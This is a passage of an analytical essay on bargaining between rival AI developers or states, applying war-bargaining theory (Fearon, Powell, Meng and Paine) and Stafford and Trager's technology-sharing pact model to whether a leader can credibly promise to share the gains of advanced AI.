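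Suppose two equal parties expect their total resources to grow by half. An equal split would multiply each party's holdings by 1.5. A party that seized 90 percent of the new total would multiply its own by 2.7 and leave its rival poorer than before. On a logarithmic scale, the gain from the grab is 2.4 times the gain from the equal split. If total resources instead grow a thousandfold, the equal split multiplies each party's holdings by 1,000 and the grab multiplies the grabber's by 1,800, a gain only 9 percent larger on the same scale. If a failed grab would leave the grabber where it started, the attempt is worthwhile in the first case when its chance of success exceeds 41 percent, and in the second only when it exceeds 92 percent.

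On a logarithmic scale, increasing a party's share from half of the total to 90 percent adds the same value however large the total is. Growth favours sharing because it gives each party more to lose. Drexler's 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, adds that real preferences may favour sharing more strongly than a logarithmic scale does. Most people would care far more about going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 than from $100 million to $200 million, but a logarithmic scale treats these gains as equal.

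Some parties, however, always want more resources. Forethought gives the example of people whose moral aims make twice the resources twice as valuable to them. A government or founder that wants to spread an ideology worldwide might think similarly. To such a party, half of everything is worth only half as much as winning. If it had a 70 percent chance of winning, it would demand 70 percent of the total, and avoiding catastrophe would be its only reason to deal.

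A leader who enjoyed gambling would demand still more. Although he names Hitler as a possible exception, Fearon doubts that many heads of state have been like this, since one who kept gambling with the state could expect to lose it eventually. AI company founders who lose the race, however, may still be rich and live in a secure country, so a guaranteed share protects them from a smaller loss.

Concern for rank is a more serious problem. Suppose each side cares only about the ratio of its resources to its rival's, again on a logarithmic scale. Winning by 10,000 units to 1 is worth 4, losing is worth −4 and an equal split is worth 0. At even odds the race is also worth 0, so the split offers no improvement. At any other odds, terms that are better than the race for one side are worse for the other, so risk aversion doesn't make a deal possible that benefits both.

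Political rhetoric often describes AI as this kind of contest. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Sharing income helps only if the parties are competing for income, and Drexler concedes that a desire for power over others remains a problem even amid abundance. His argument also relies on defences strong enough that one party's wealth need not threaten another. He believes such defences are possible but says they need more study.

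The leader and follower could even make a deal over first place. Fearon points out that parties can settle a dispute over something indivisible by taking turns or drawing lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts. If the two sides in the earlier example drew lots for first place, with a 70 percent chance for the leader, and this reduced the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 10 percent, the leader's chance of coming first without a catastrophe would rise from 49 to 63 percent, and the follower's from 21 to 27 percent. But the loser would have to accept second place, and it is hard to imagine either government agreeing to that. Fearon similarly notes that alternating kings could in principle have settled the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, but would have violated too many conventions.

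### Can rivals agree on the odds?

If both sides are confident of winning, which political scientists call mutual optimism, there may be no split that both will accept. In Fearon's example, two parties each certain of victory would value fighting at $80, so each would demand at least $80 of the $100. If the United States and China each believed they had a 95 percent chance of winning, each would demand 6,310 units, for a total of 12,620 when only 10,000 exist.

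How optimistic two sides can be and still reach a deal depends on where the gain comes from. With logarithmic utility, two equally confident sides can agree on an even split as long as neither puts its chance of winning above about 92 percent. If one side believes its chance is 95 percent and the other 50, the smallest shares they would accept add up to only 6,410 units. The limit on optimism is much lower for parties that don't mind risk. With catastrophe risks of 0.3 and 0.1, their estimates can add up to no more than about 129 percent, so they can reach a deal if each thinks its chance is 60 percent but not if each thinks it is 70 percent.

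Perfectly rational parties with the same information would agree on the odds. Fearon therefore traces rational disagreement to private information and each side's reasons to conceal or misrepresent it. He gives the example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia believed that Japan wouldn't dare to attack and refused to make real concessions. Announcing that its army was strong would not have helped Japan, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

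AI developers have similar secrets. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not which algorithms run there or what the resulting AI can do. The post predicts that this problem will worsen as developers keep their best models internal for longer, although spies inside the leading project would help. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong, and that one side may not know that its own systems have already been compromised by its rival. A follower that claims to be close behind might be telling the truth or just want better terms.

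*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) shows how such uncertainty can prevent a deal that both sides would prefer. In its model, one side makes a single offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak. Suppose that in an AI race with the catastrophe risks above, the follower has either a 10 or a 40 percent chance of winning, and only the follower knows which. A weak follower would accept 8 percent of the prize, while a strong one would need 31 percent.

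If the leader offers 31 percent, the follower accepts whether it is weak or strong. If the leader offers 8 percent, it keeps more when the follower is weak but ends up in a race when the follower is strong. When the leader thinks the follower is less than about 51 percent likely to be strong, the low offer is better for the leader on average, so it is rational to risk a race for the chance to keep more.

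Mark Fey and Kris Ramsay argued in 2007 that mutual optimism cannot lead rational states to war. Slantchev and Tarar reply that this result depends on assuming that either side can impose peace on an opponent that prefers war. A developer usually can't impose restraint on a rival that prefers to race, so the reply also applies to AI.

OscarD suggests that the two countries build one superintelligence together and let it reach its own moral conclusions after studying both Western and Chinese texts. Each side might accept this because it expects its own values to prevail. Both governments would have to trust a machine's judgment, and OscarD admits that the proposal is far outside current political debate.

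### Why the gain shrinks as the winner becomes clear

A deal insures each side against losing, and insurance is worth most when the outcome is uncertain. In the table above, the room for agreement falls from 98 percent of the total at even odds to 9 percent when the leader has a 99 percent chance of winning. Forethought argues that both sides should therefore prefer an early deal, even if one of them is already well ahead.

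The proof starts from the fact that rational parties can't expect their estimate of the odds to move in a particular direction. If they did, they would already have changed it. Suppose the leader's chance is 80 percent today and next year's news is equally likely to move it to 65 or 95 percent. The room for agreement is 84 percent of the total today. Next year it will be 96 percent if the leader's chance falls and 37 percent if it rises, an average of 66. Bad news for the follower removes more room than good news adds, and this is true from any starting point.

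The leader may still want to wait. Suppose that each side always receives its minimum plus half of what is left. The leader would get 58 percent of the total today, and either 52 or 82 percent next year. With logarithmic utility, the leader values that prospect the same as a guaranteed 65 percent, so it would turn down 58 percent now. The follower would get either 48 or 18 percent next year, which it values the same as a guaranteed 30 percent. Both sides therefore do better than waiting if they agree today to give the leader between 65 and 70 percent, but the follower has to accept a smaller share to settle early.

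Forethought describes this payment as coming out of the surplus that delay would destroy. But a deal made next year would still divide all 10,000 units, so the parties here lose only about 5 percent of the total by waiting, because their shares become more uncertain. This is much less than the 18 points by which the room for agreement shrinks. If the parties keep racing while they negotiate, the added catastrophe risk may be a stronger reason to settle early. They also risk one of them winning before they agree.

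The calculation assumes that both sides have the same information. A leader that privately expects its next system to widen the gap has more to gain by stalling, and the follower may mistake the delay for ordinary hard bargaining.

Once the leader is certain to win, the smallest share it would accept is all 10,000 units. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect the winner to have no incentive to share once superintelligence exists. An early deal can get the winner to share only if the parties are willing to set terms before they know what they are dividing, and if something binds the leader to those terms when it would no longer accept them.

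## Why a leader's promise to share may not be believed

A leader may sincerely promise to share power and still have no reason to keep the promise after it wins. A follower that foresees this may race now, even though racing would leave both worse off. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is one of Fearon's two main explanations for war between rational states. Unlike the other, private information, a commitment problem can prevent a deal even if the parties agree about the odds and understand each other's motives perfectly.

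When power is shifting, the side gaining strength can offer generous terms, but it can't bind itself not to demand more once it is stronger. The declining side may then fight even if it expects no attack, because it fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept". In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia had reason to promise restraint but would have had no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger, so the promise wasn't worth proposing. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made Germany more willing to risk one.

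In AI development, the leader is the side gaining strength if its lead is growing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war and attributes this risk more to commitment problems than to private information.

### The follower's choice

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the argument a general form. A simple version has two periods, now and later, and five quantities:

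- v₁ is the value at stake now, and v₂ is the value at stake later, when advanced AI exists.
- p₁ is the follower's chance of winning if it contests the outcome now, and p₂ is its chance if it waits and contests the outcome later. The winner takes everything from then on.
- d is the share of the value that a conflict destroys. The conflict could be a war or an all-out race, and in a race d mostly represents the added catastrophe risk.

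If the follower contests the outcome now, it can expect p₁(1−d)(v₁+v₂). If it waits, the leader can give it all of v₁ immediately. Later, however, the leader needs to give it only enough to make fighting pointless, which is p₂(1−d)v₂. The leader would have reason to break any more generous promise. The follower therefore contests the outcome now if:

p₁(1−d)(v₁ + v₂) > v₁ + p₂(1−d)v₂

Suppose nearly all the value lies in the future, with v₁ = 0.1 and v₂ = 10. A conflict destroys a fifth of the value (d = 0.2), and the follower's chance of winning falls from 0.4 now to 0.05 later. Contesting the outcome now is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 10.1 = 3.23 to the follower, but the most the leader can credibly offer is 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.5. The follower therefore fights or races, and the conflict destroys 2.02 of the value.

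The leader can expect 4.85 from the conflict, so both sides would gain if it could bind itself to give the follower 4 and keep 6.1. But once the follower's chance of winning has fallen to 5 percent, the leader can cut the follower's share almost to nothing, and the follower knows this in advance. The follower can believe a sufficient offer only if its later chance of winning stays at or above about 39 percent, almost as high as it is now.

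This calculation uses Fearon's assumption that the side gaining strength dictates the later terms. Powell allows that side to concede everything except what it could secure by fighting. In the example, the leader could secure 7.6 of the later 10 units by fighting, so it could credibly promise the follower the other 2.4. With the 0.1 available now, its best offer is 2.5, still less than the 3.23 the follower needs.

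| Follower's later chance of winning | Best credible offer if the leader dictates terms | Best credible offer if the leader is as generous as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 15% | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 40% | 3.3 | 5.3 |

With a generous leader, a deal becomes possible once the follower's later chance reaches about 14 percent. The offers in the two columns differ by 2 units, the amount a later conflict would destroy. A leader that dictates terms keeps the 2 units saved by avoiding conflict, while a generous one gives them to the follower. If the leader could defeat the follower later without any destruction, there would be nothing to save, and its best offer would be only 0.6 in either case. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage might be close to that position.

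For the same reason, a shared fear of catastrophe may not make a promise believable. If the leader dictates terms, the follower in this example prefers to wait only when conflict would destroy at least 97 percent of the value. If the leader is as generous as possible, the threshold falls to about 25 percent, but only because a later conflict would still harm the leader. A weak follower may be able to make the race dangerous today but have no way to threaten the leader once it is over.

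These models don't explain every war. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that the models predict peaceful behaviour from rising states, which gain by waiting. Germany and Japan were weak but rising before the Second World War, and both went to war. A leader whose advantage is growing might likewise attack first, even though the follower has more reason to do so in these models.

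### Why money can't replace retained power

In the example, only 1 percent of the total value is available now, so even if the leader handed over all of it, the payment would fall far short of what the follower would need to hold back. If about 29 percent were available now, the leader could pay the follower enough to hold back, even if the leader dictated the later terms. A company might raise some of this money by selling shares in its future profits, because courts protect its investors. A state could borrow, but a lender would have to consider whether a country that may soon dominate all others would repay its debts.

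The power the follower keeps makes a much larger difference. Every 10 percentage points added to the follower's later chance of winning raises the leader's credible offer by 0.8, eight times all the value available today. Money cannot replace the power to resist later when nearly all the value lies in the future.

A leader may therefore gain by limiting its own strength or helping the follower keep up. Fearon finds a precedent in the European balance of power, where states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did. Those compensating gains gave the other states less reason to start a preventive war.

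A leader's promise is harder to believe when the follower must give up power in return for it, because the leader could then use that power to demand more. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad, in large part because he might use them to press for more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to commit himself not to do so may have contributed to the Winter War. A follower that closes its data centres in exchange for future income takes a similar risk.

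Small concessions are safer in the territorial models. Powell calculates that a concession is sure to cause war only if it shifts the odds by at least d/(1−d), where d is the share of the value that conflict destroys. If conflict destroys a fifth of the value, that threshold is 25 percentage points. Below it, the declining side can accept a gradual loss because it receives some benefits in every period. But if most of the value of AI arrives at the end, small steps don't help. A follower whose chance falls slowly from 40 to 5 percent still has only a 5 percent chance when most of the value arrives.

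The expense of keeping both sides strong can itself lead to conflict. Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. An arrangement that requires both sides to maintain enormous data centres and defences could likewise tempt one of them to attack, even if both believe that deterrence works.

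### Reputation and sanctions

States often keep agreements that no court can enforce because they would lose trust, trade or future cooperation by breaking them. Forethought argues that these penalties fail if a state can gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking its word. In the example, the follower needs a promise of 3.13 units later, in addition to the 0.1 it receives now. A leader that dictates terms could cut the later share to 0.4 and gain 2.73. To deter it, sanctions and loss of reputation would have to take away at least that much, which is more than a quarter of everything then at stake. The countries imposing the sanctions might no longer be able to hurt the leader.

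Fearon illustrates the difficulty with two gunslingers. Each would prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly often cooperate because they can retaliate if betrayed. A dead gunslinger can't retaliate, so it makes no difference how long the two expect to live side by side. A follower is in the same position if a single breach by the leader would leave it unable to respond.

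Drawing lots for first place has the same problem. Powell compares such a draw to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit but is of little use if the loser can ignore the result. He concludes that disputes over things that can't be divided are really commitment problems.

Reputation still matters if AI gives the leader a large but not decisive advantage, because the leader will continue to need allies and trading partners. It also matters before the leader pulls far ahead. But keeping small promises during that time is weak evidence that the leader will keep a much larger one later, because others could still punish it for breaking the small ones.

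A shorter agreement requires less trust, but the parties will have to renegotiate when it ends. Forethought warns that the new terms would favour whoever had become stronger. If both sides expect this, they may race to improve their bargaining positions before the agreement expires, and that race could make it collapse early.

### How rulers share power with their rivals

Rulers and their domestic rivals also struggle to make believable promises. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that Western elites extended voting rights in the nineteenth century to prevent unrest and revolution. Elites could have offered the poor money, but that wouldn't have guaranteed future payments. Extending the vote changed who would make future decisions, so it acted as a commitment to redistribution. *A Theory of Political Transitions* stresses that the threat of revolution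 is often temporary. A population that accepts only money during a crisis may lose its bargaining power when the crisis passes.

The political scientist Carles Boix also helped develop this explanation, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. The article notes that democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. The timing fits the theory but can't show that fear of revolution caused the reforms.

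A follower in AI development may have a similarly short time in which it can still catch up or disrupt the leader's work. It would do better to use that time to obtain lasting power than income.

In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) say a ruler shares power only by giving a rival some of the benefits of rule and also shifting power so that taking those benefits back would harm the ruler. They call benefits without enforcement a "pure spoils transfer". In Saudi Arabia, for example, citizens receive well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs don't help them resist the government. By this definition, a pledge to send a rival country part of the income from AI would not count as sharing power.

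Institutions such as courts and parliaments can enforce a bargain if rulers would suffer for ignoring them. When these institutions are weak, a promise to share power through them is hard to believe. Meng and colleagues give the example of Sudan, where the military promised elections within 39 months of the 2019 change of regime, but it faced few constraints and was still in power in 2022. They also describe a 2021 model by Powell in which a ruler can agree to share power and then work to stop the agreement from taking hold. The rival refuses the offer if the ruler is likely enough to succeed.

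The rival can instead hold the means of force. A ruler can appoint a defence minister who controls the army, or a government can end a civil war by letting rebels keep their weapons. Rebels who disarm lose their bargaining power, and the government can then break its promises. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin assume that a government cannot share power with rebels unless the rebels stay armed.

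Arms also allow the recipient to attack. Iraqi governments have at times granted autonomy to the Kurds in the north, whose Peshmerga militia made that autonomy hard to revoke. When wars with the United States weakened the Iraqi government in 1991 and 2003, the Kurds used their own government and militia to secede in practice, though not formally.

According to Meng and colleagues, Philip Roessler expects power sharing in postcolonial Africa to cause conflict, while Meng, in earlier work, expected it to bring stability. Both accept that a place in government makes it easier for rivals to stage a coup. Roessler assumes that rivals still can't trust the ruler's promises, so they take the opportunity. Meng assumes that their new position protects their share, so they have less reason to attempt a coup. Researchers have done little to establish when each assumption is correct.

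### Which conditions carry over to AI

Meng and colleagues identify three conditions for a ruler to share power. The rival must be able to punish a refusal, the rival must be willing to leave the ruler alone after receiving a share, and the ruler must be willing to accept the loss of income and control.

Sharing power in AI also requires a credible threat to the leader. In Meng's work on Africa, leaders who started out weak had to share power, as Ahmadou Ahidjo did in Cameroon, while those who started out strong could rule without constraints. This is another reason to expect a deal when the leading AI developer is only narrowly ahead.

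Rivals can also punish a ruler by withdrawing something valuable. Medieval monarchs granted representation to towns partly because merchants could hide their wealth from tax collectors. Followers might similarly withhold engineers or equipment that the leader needs. But this threat would weaken if AI could do the engineers' work or design replacements for the equipment, so followers may lose it when they need it most.

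The second condition is at least as demanding for AI. Just as a recipient of power inside a state might stage a coup, a follower might attempt a breakout, especially if the leader has shared the technology itself. Paine finds that raising a rival's strength from low to intermediate can hasten a ruler's overthrow. Giving a follower a moderate share of computing power could likewise make it more dangerous without making the leader's promise much more credible.

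Rulers may refuse to share even when sharing would keep them in office permanently. In another of Paine's models, a ruler who excludes a strong rival can delay the conflict long enough to collect large gains first. An AI leader has another reason to delay if the follower is becoming weaker, because the conflict may never happen.

A government may also prefer conflict when its country would benefit from a deal. In an example based on Powell's model of domestic politics, a leading state has a 60 percent chance of winning a conflict that would destroy a fifth of the value at stake. The state would be better off with any share above 48 percent than with conflict, and its rival would concede up to 68 percent. But whoever governs the state keeps 80 percent of its gains, and the current government has a 50 percent chance of staying in power under a deal and a 90 percent chance after a victory. That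 government would demand at least 71 percent, which is more than the rival would concede, so there would be no deal.

The domestic theory fits AI less well where it assumes that rulers need other people. In a model by Roger Myerson that Meng and colleagues describe, a ruler depends on supporters to defend the regime. A court or parliament lets these supporters learn when the ruler has cheated one of them, so they can withdraw their help together. Several followers could use a joint council in the same way while the leader still depended on them. If the leader's AI could replace their contributions, the leader would have less to fear from the council.

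Voting rights also provide less protection between states than within them. Poor citizens could use the vote because they outnumbered the elite, and the elite would have needed violence to take it back. A leading state could ignore a vote in an international body without using violence.

Companies within one country are in a different position because they are subject to courts. Meng and colleagues describe a similar case in the American South before the 1960s, where one-party state governments suppressed votes but still had to obey the federal Supreme Court.

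Trust can strengthen a bargain that institutions can't enforce. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that regimes founded by rebels tend to last because their leaders share power with commanders who fought beside them, and that this history makes the leaders' promises to share credible. The United States and China have no comparable history in AI, and a race would give them little chance to build one.

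## Sharing technology with a follower that can still race

A leader's promise is easier to believe if the follower can go back to racing as soon as the leader breaks it. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a deal that relies on this threat. The leader shares its older discoveries, and in return the follower does no research of its own. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states civilian nuclear technology on similar terms. The paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022, and it still appears with that date and no journal in *International institutions and agreements*, a publication list from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

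### How the pact works

Two states each have a stock of AI knowledge, which the model counts in discoveries. The leader starts at least one discovery ahead, and the difference between the two stocks is the gap. Each period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν. With probability φ it also causes a failure, such as an accident, that costs both states λ.
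3. Any discovery that goes beyond what both states already knew has a probability θ of being transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race.
4. If the race continues, the state that is ahead can give the other some or all of the knowledge it lacks.

The amount of knowledge needed for the breakthrough is therefore random. θ never changes, so the states get no warning that the breakthrough is close.

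Each discovery is worth α in every later period. A state receives all of α if only it has the discovery, and half if both states have it. The state that reaches transformative AI first also gains τ in every later period, while the other loses κ. Both states value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now.

Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The follower causes no failures, because the leader has already tested everything it hands over. The leader keeps the last discovery, which turns out to be transformative AI.

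If the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, or if the follower does any research, the pact ends and both states act as they would have without it, which usually means a race. Game theorists call this permanent punishment a grim trigger. The threat is credible because neither state could then do better by changing only its own actions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a similar threat in a model where rivals agree to slow down, and finds that it can work even if they discover a breach late. But a permanent race would hurt the follower too, so a leader might expect the follower to forgive one breach and resume the deal. The grim trigger rules this out by assumption.

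### Who keeps the pact at each gap

In Stafford and Trager's main example, δ is 0.95, ν is 0.4, θ is 0.1 and α is 0.9. Each state that does research causes failures that reduce both sides' payoffs by an average of 0.25 a period (λφ). The winner gains 1 a period (τ) and the loser loses 4 (κ). Under the pact, the breakthrough takes 25 periods on average, and the follower can expect to receive nine discoveries before then.

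Stafford and Trager plot each state's incentive to cooperate but don't print the values. Solving the model with their settings gives the following figures, which show the same pattern as their graph:

| Gap | Follower's gain from keeping the pact | Leader's gain from keeping the pact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.1 | 3.1 | Follower races |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | Pact holds |
| 3 | 5.8 | −0.5 | Leader stops sharing |
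| 4 | 7.8 | −1.2 | Leader stops sharing |

Measured against a world in which all research stops, the pact is worth −2.4 to the follower, however far behind it is. A race is worth 1.7 to the follower when it is one discovery behind and has a good chance of overtaking, but −4.7 when it is two behind. The follower therefore prefers the pact once it is at least two discoveries behind.

The leader is tempted to cheat whenever it owes the follower a discovery. Sharing it lowers the leader's payoff by half of α, or 0.45, in every later period, a loss of 8.55 in present value. Refusing avoids that loss but starts a race. At a gap of 2, keeping the pact is worth 9.3 to the leader, more than it loses by sharing, so it shares. At a gap of 3, the follower is less likely to catch up, so the leader has less to fear from a race. Keeping the pact is then worth only 8.1, so the leader refuses.

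Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. Some other settings allow an agreement at several gaps, but in this example the agreement is fragile. If α rises from 0.9 to 1.1, there is no gap at which both sides cooperate, because discoveries become more valuable to keep and to pursue. We also can't tell from the model whether the American lead over China of about seven months is too small or too large, because the gap is measured in discoveries, with no way to convert them into months.

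### Why higher stakes can help

When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the pact fails at every gap. The follower now accepts even at a gap of 1, because losing would hurt it less. But the leader refuses, because being overtaken would also hurt it less, and preventing that no longer justifies sharing.

The follower's chance of winning shrinks as it falls further behind, so there is always some gap large enough that it would cooperate. Whether the leader would still cooperate at that gap depends on how much it fears a race. Higher stakes make the leader willing to share at larger gaps, until there are gaps at which both would cooperate.

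An arrangement that made losing less bad for either side would weaken the leader's reason to share technology during the race, which complicates the case for sharing the prize.

### A follower that is far behind

A follower with almost no chance of winning does research only if ordinary discoveries pay for the effort. In the example, research costs it 1.25 a period, including the failures it causes itself, and brings in 3.8α on average. What happens at very large gaps therefore depends on α:

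| Value of a discovery (α) | What happens when the gap is very large |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.33 | The follower gives up, even if the leader shares nothing |
| About 0.33 to 0.50 | The follower would race if it received nothing, but the leader shares and the pact holds |
| Above about 0.50 | The leader refuses to share, and both race |

The boundaries depend on the example's settings, but Stafford and Trager prove that for any settings, a large enough gap prevents a race when α is at or below some threshold. They call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. In the middle row, the leader shares mainly to avoid the failures that the follower's research would cause. The Goldilocks effect can arise only in the bottom row, where any pact must be made while the follower is still a threat.

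### Cash and technology

In this model, transferring a discovery takes 0.45 a period from the leader and gives it to the follower, as a transfer of money would. Unlike money, it also stops the gap between them from growing.

If the leader pays in cash, it keeps making discoveries while the follower makes none. Suppose the follower would give up for good once the gap reaches 6. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying. At a gap of 5, the follower knows the next discovery will end the payments, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader foresees this at a gap of 4 and stops paying then. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the two sides never make the deal.

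A single large payment doesn't solve the problem, because the follower could take the money and race anyway. Like cash, access to the leader's AI through an API doesn't stop the gap in knowledge from growing.

When discoveries are frequent but transformative AI is still a long way off, sharing technology keeps the follower from racing, but cash payments do not. Frequent discoveries let the follower predict when the payments will stop. If discoveries are rare, the payments may last long enough that the follower is content to wait.

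Stafford and Trager also find settings in which only cash works. Their main example appears to be one of them when the gap is 3 or more. In that example, even a distant follower would keep racing, so it would always remain a threat. If money is worth the same to both sides, a payment of 3.2 in each period before the breakthrough would satisfy both at a gap of 2 and at every larger gap. The leader is less tempted to skip a payment of 3.2 than to withhold a discovery worth 8.55. Technology therefore has an advantage over cash only when the follower's ability to hurt the leader would otherwise fade.

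### When one side can hide its work

Stafford and Trager test whether the pact holds when the follower can do research in secret while still receiving technology from the leader. The follower can't use its secret discoveries without revealing them, and a failure would expose it. Under some settings of the model, the follower would cheat, so the leader refuses the deal. But the follower sometimes has no reason to cheat, especially if transformative AI is far away or failures are likely or damaging. Even a follower that could never be caught might prefer to save the cost of research, since it receives the leader's older discoveries for free.

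In another version, the follower can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader has to hand one over at fixed intervals, however its research is going. A run of bad luck may close the gap completely and leave the leader with nothing to give. The follower can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the pact can collapse even when both sides are honest. A deal is still possible if discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, their value is moderate, and each is unlikely to be transformative AI.

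In each version, only one side can hide its work, so neither shows what would happen if both could. A real agreement would also have to define what counts as a discovery. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

### What the leader keeps

The pact guarantees that the leader reaches transformative AI first, after which the follower loses 4 a period forever. The follower can expect to receive nine discoveries worth a total of 4.05 a period, which roughly offsets this loss. But the benefits begin at different times, and the leader's research also exposes the follower to failures. Overall, the follower ends up slightly worse off than if both sides had stopped all research at the start, and it accepts the pact only because a race would be worse.

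About 43 percent of the value of the shared technology reaches the follower after the leader has won, when the follower can no longer threaten to race. The model assumes that the follower keeps these benefits, because neither side can act after the breakthrough, but a leader with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to take them away. The pact therefore shares interim technology, while the leader keeps the final power.

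The pact doesn't slow the leader down either, since the leader does research in every period with or without it. The safety gain comes from stopping the follower's research, which removes the follower's failures. The model includes no choice between speed and safety, and it assumes that transformative AI itself carries no catastrophe risk. Stafford and Trager expect that a leader without a competitor would feel less pressure to neglect safety, but they don't model this.

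The assumption that θ never changes also makes the pact look more stable than it might be. If each discovery in the example had a 30 percent chance of being transformative AI, instead of 10 percent, the pact would not hold at any gap. The follower would refuse at any gap up to 4, because it could expect only about two more discoveries before losing. The leader would refuse at a gap of 4 or more. If both sides could see the breakthrough approaching, they would expect the pact to fail near the end, and either might break it earlier.

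Finally, the model assumes that a follower can stop research for many periods and then restart at full strength. But its engineers might leave and its data centres might become outdated. Its threat to race would then weaken even if its knowledge kept pace. To keep the threat credible, a pact might have to let the follower keep researchers and enough computing power to return to the race, but these would also make cheating easier.

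### Would transfers help the follower catch up?

If the leader keeps to the schedule and the follower does no research, the gap stays constant. The leader shares late enough to stay ahead, unlike the competing labs in Gan's model that publish immediately. But if the pact collapses, the follower starts racing with more knowledge than it would have had without the pact.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how quickly a follower can catch up through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's work. Diffusion closes about 11 percent of the remaining capability gap each month. A follower that starts six months behind gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan chose the model's settings to match a scenario, so the 81 percent is a result of the model, not a measurement.

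By the same equations, a follower that learned nothing from the leader would need about 20 months. If the leader handed over enough knowledge to halve the gap at once, the follower would need about eight and a half months. A large transfer would therefore leave the leader less time to respond if the follower broke the deal. The effect is smaller than the transfer's size might suggest, because a follower closer to the leader has less left to learn from it.

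Gan's model also accounts for how more capable AI speeds up research. Sharing technology can therefore increase a follower's speed as well as its knowledge. Stafford and Trager's model assumes that a follower makes discoveries at the same rate however much it knows, which probably understates what the leader risks by sharing.

### When a closer race is safer

Helping a follower catch up doesn't always increase the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary draft, studies when a state would use a powerful technology before learning how to make it safe. In the model, two states gain knowledge over time, and in each period each can wait or deploy a version of the technology. The most powerful version a state can build is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both. A state that knows more can deploy the same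 capability more safely.

Suppose the winner of a race receives 0, the loser receives −e, and both receive −1 in a disaster, where e is enmity, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose also that a follower that deploys its best version has a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and that otherwise nothing changes. If the follower would be sure to lose by waiting, deploying changes its expected payoff by 0.5e − 0.2, so it does better to wait at an enmity of 0.3 but to deploy at 0.6.

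If this follower caught up with the leader, it might be able to deploy the same capability with only a 5 percent risk of disaster. Sharing knowledge with a hostile and capable follower can therefore make the race safer. But a follower that is less hostile, or too weak to gamble, would have waited without help, so helping it catch up can increase the danger by giving it a reason to deploy.

Safety knowledge can backfire in a similar way. In one of the paper's examples, where enmity is 0.3, the states avoid deploying their most powerful versions if the risk of disaster is above about 20 percent and always deploy them if it is below about 17 percent. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, though a much larger reduction would make the race safer. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results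 until the results reduce the risk substantially.

With more than two competitors, it can matter which follower gets help. When enmity and the followers' ability to gamble are both moderate, having two leaders and one follower can be safer than a three-way tie or one leader with two followers.

Lower enmity, by contrast, never increases the risk in this model. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that creating institutions to build trust between rivals may do more good than trying to widen or narrow the gap.

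## Noticing a breach in time to answer it

Stafford and Trager's pact relies on retaliation. If either side breaks it, both go back to racing. For such a threat to work, each side must be able to see the other's strength, no single breach can be decisive, and both must value the future enough to pass up a gain today. In most models retaliation means racing again, though some writers would threaten sabotage instead.

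A short example shows how much the future has to matter. Suppose that two countries play the earlier prisoner's dilemma every month. Each gets 6 if both hold back, 5 if both race, and 7 if it races alone. After any breach, both race forever. Let δ be the value today of receiving 1 next month. A country that complies gets 6 every month, while a country that breaks the agreement gets 7 once and 5 from then on. Complying is at least as good if:

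6/(1 − δ) ≥ 7 + 5δ/(1 − δ)

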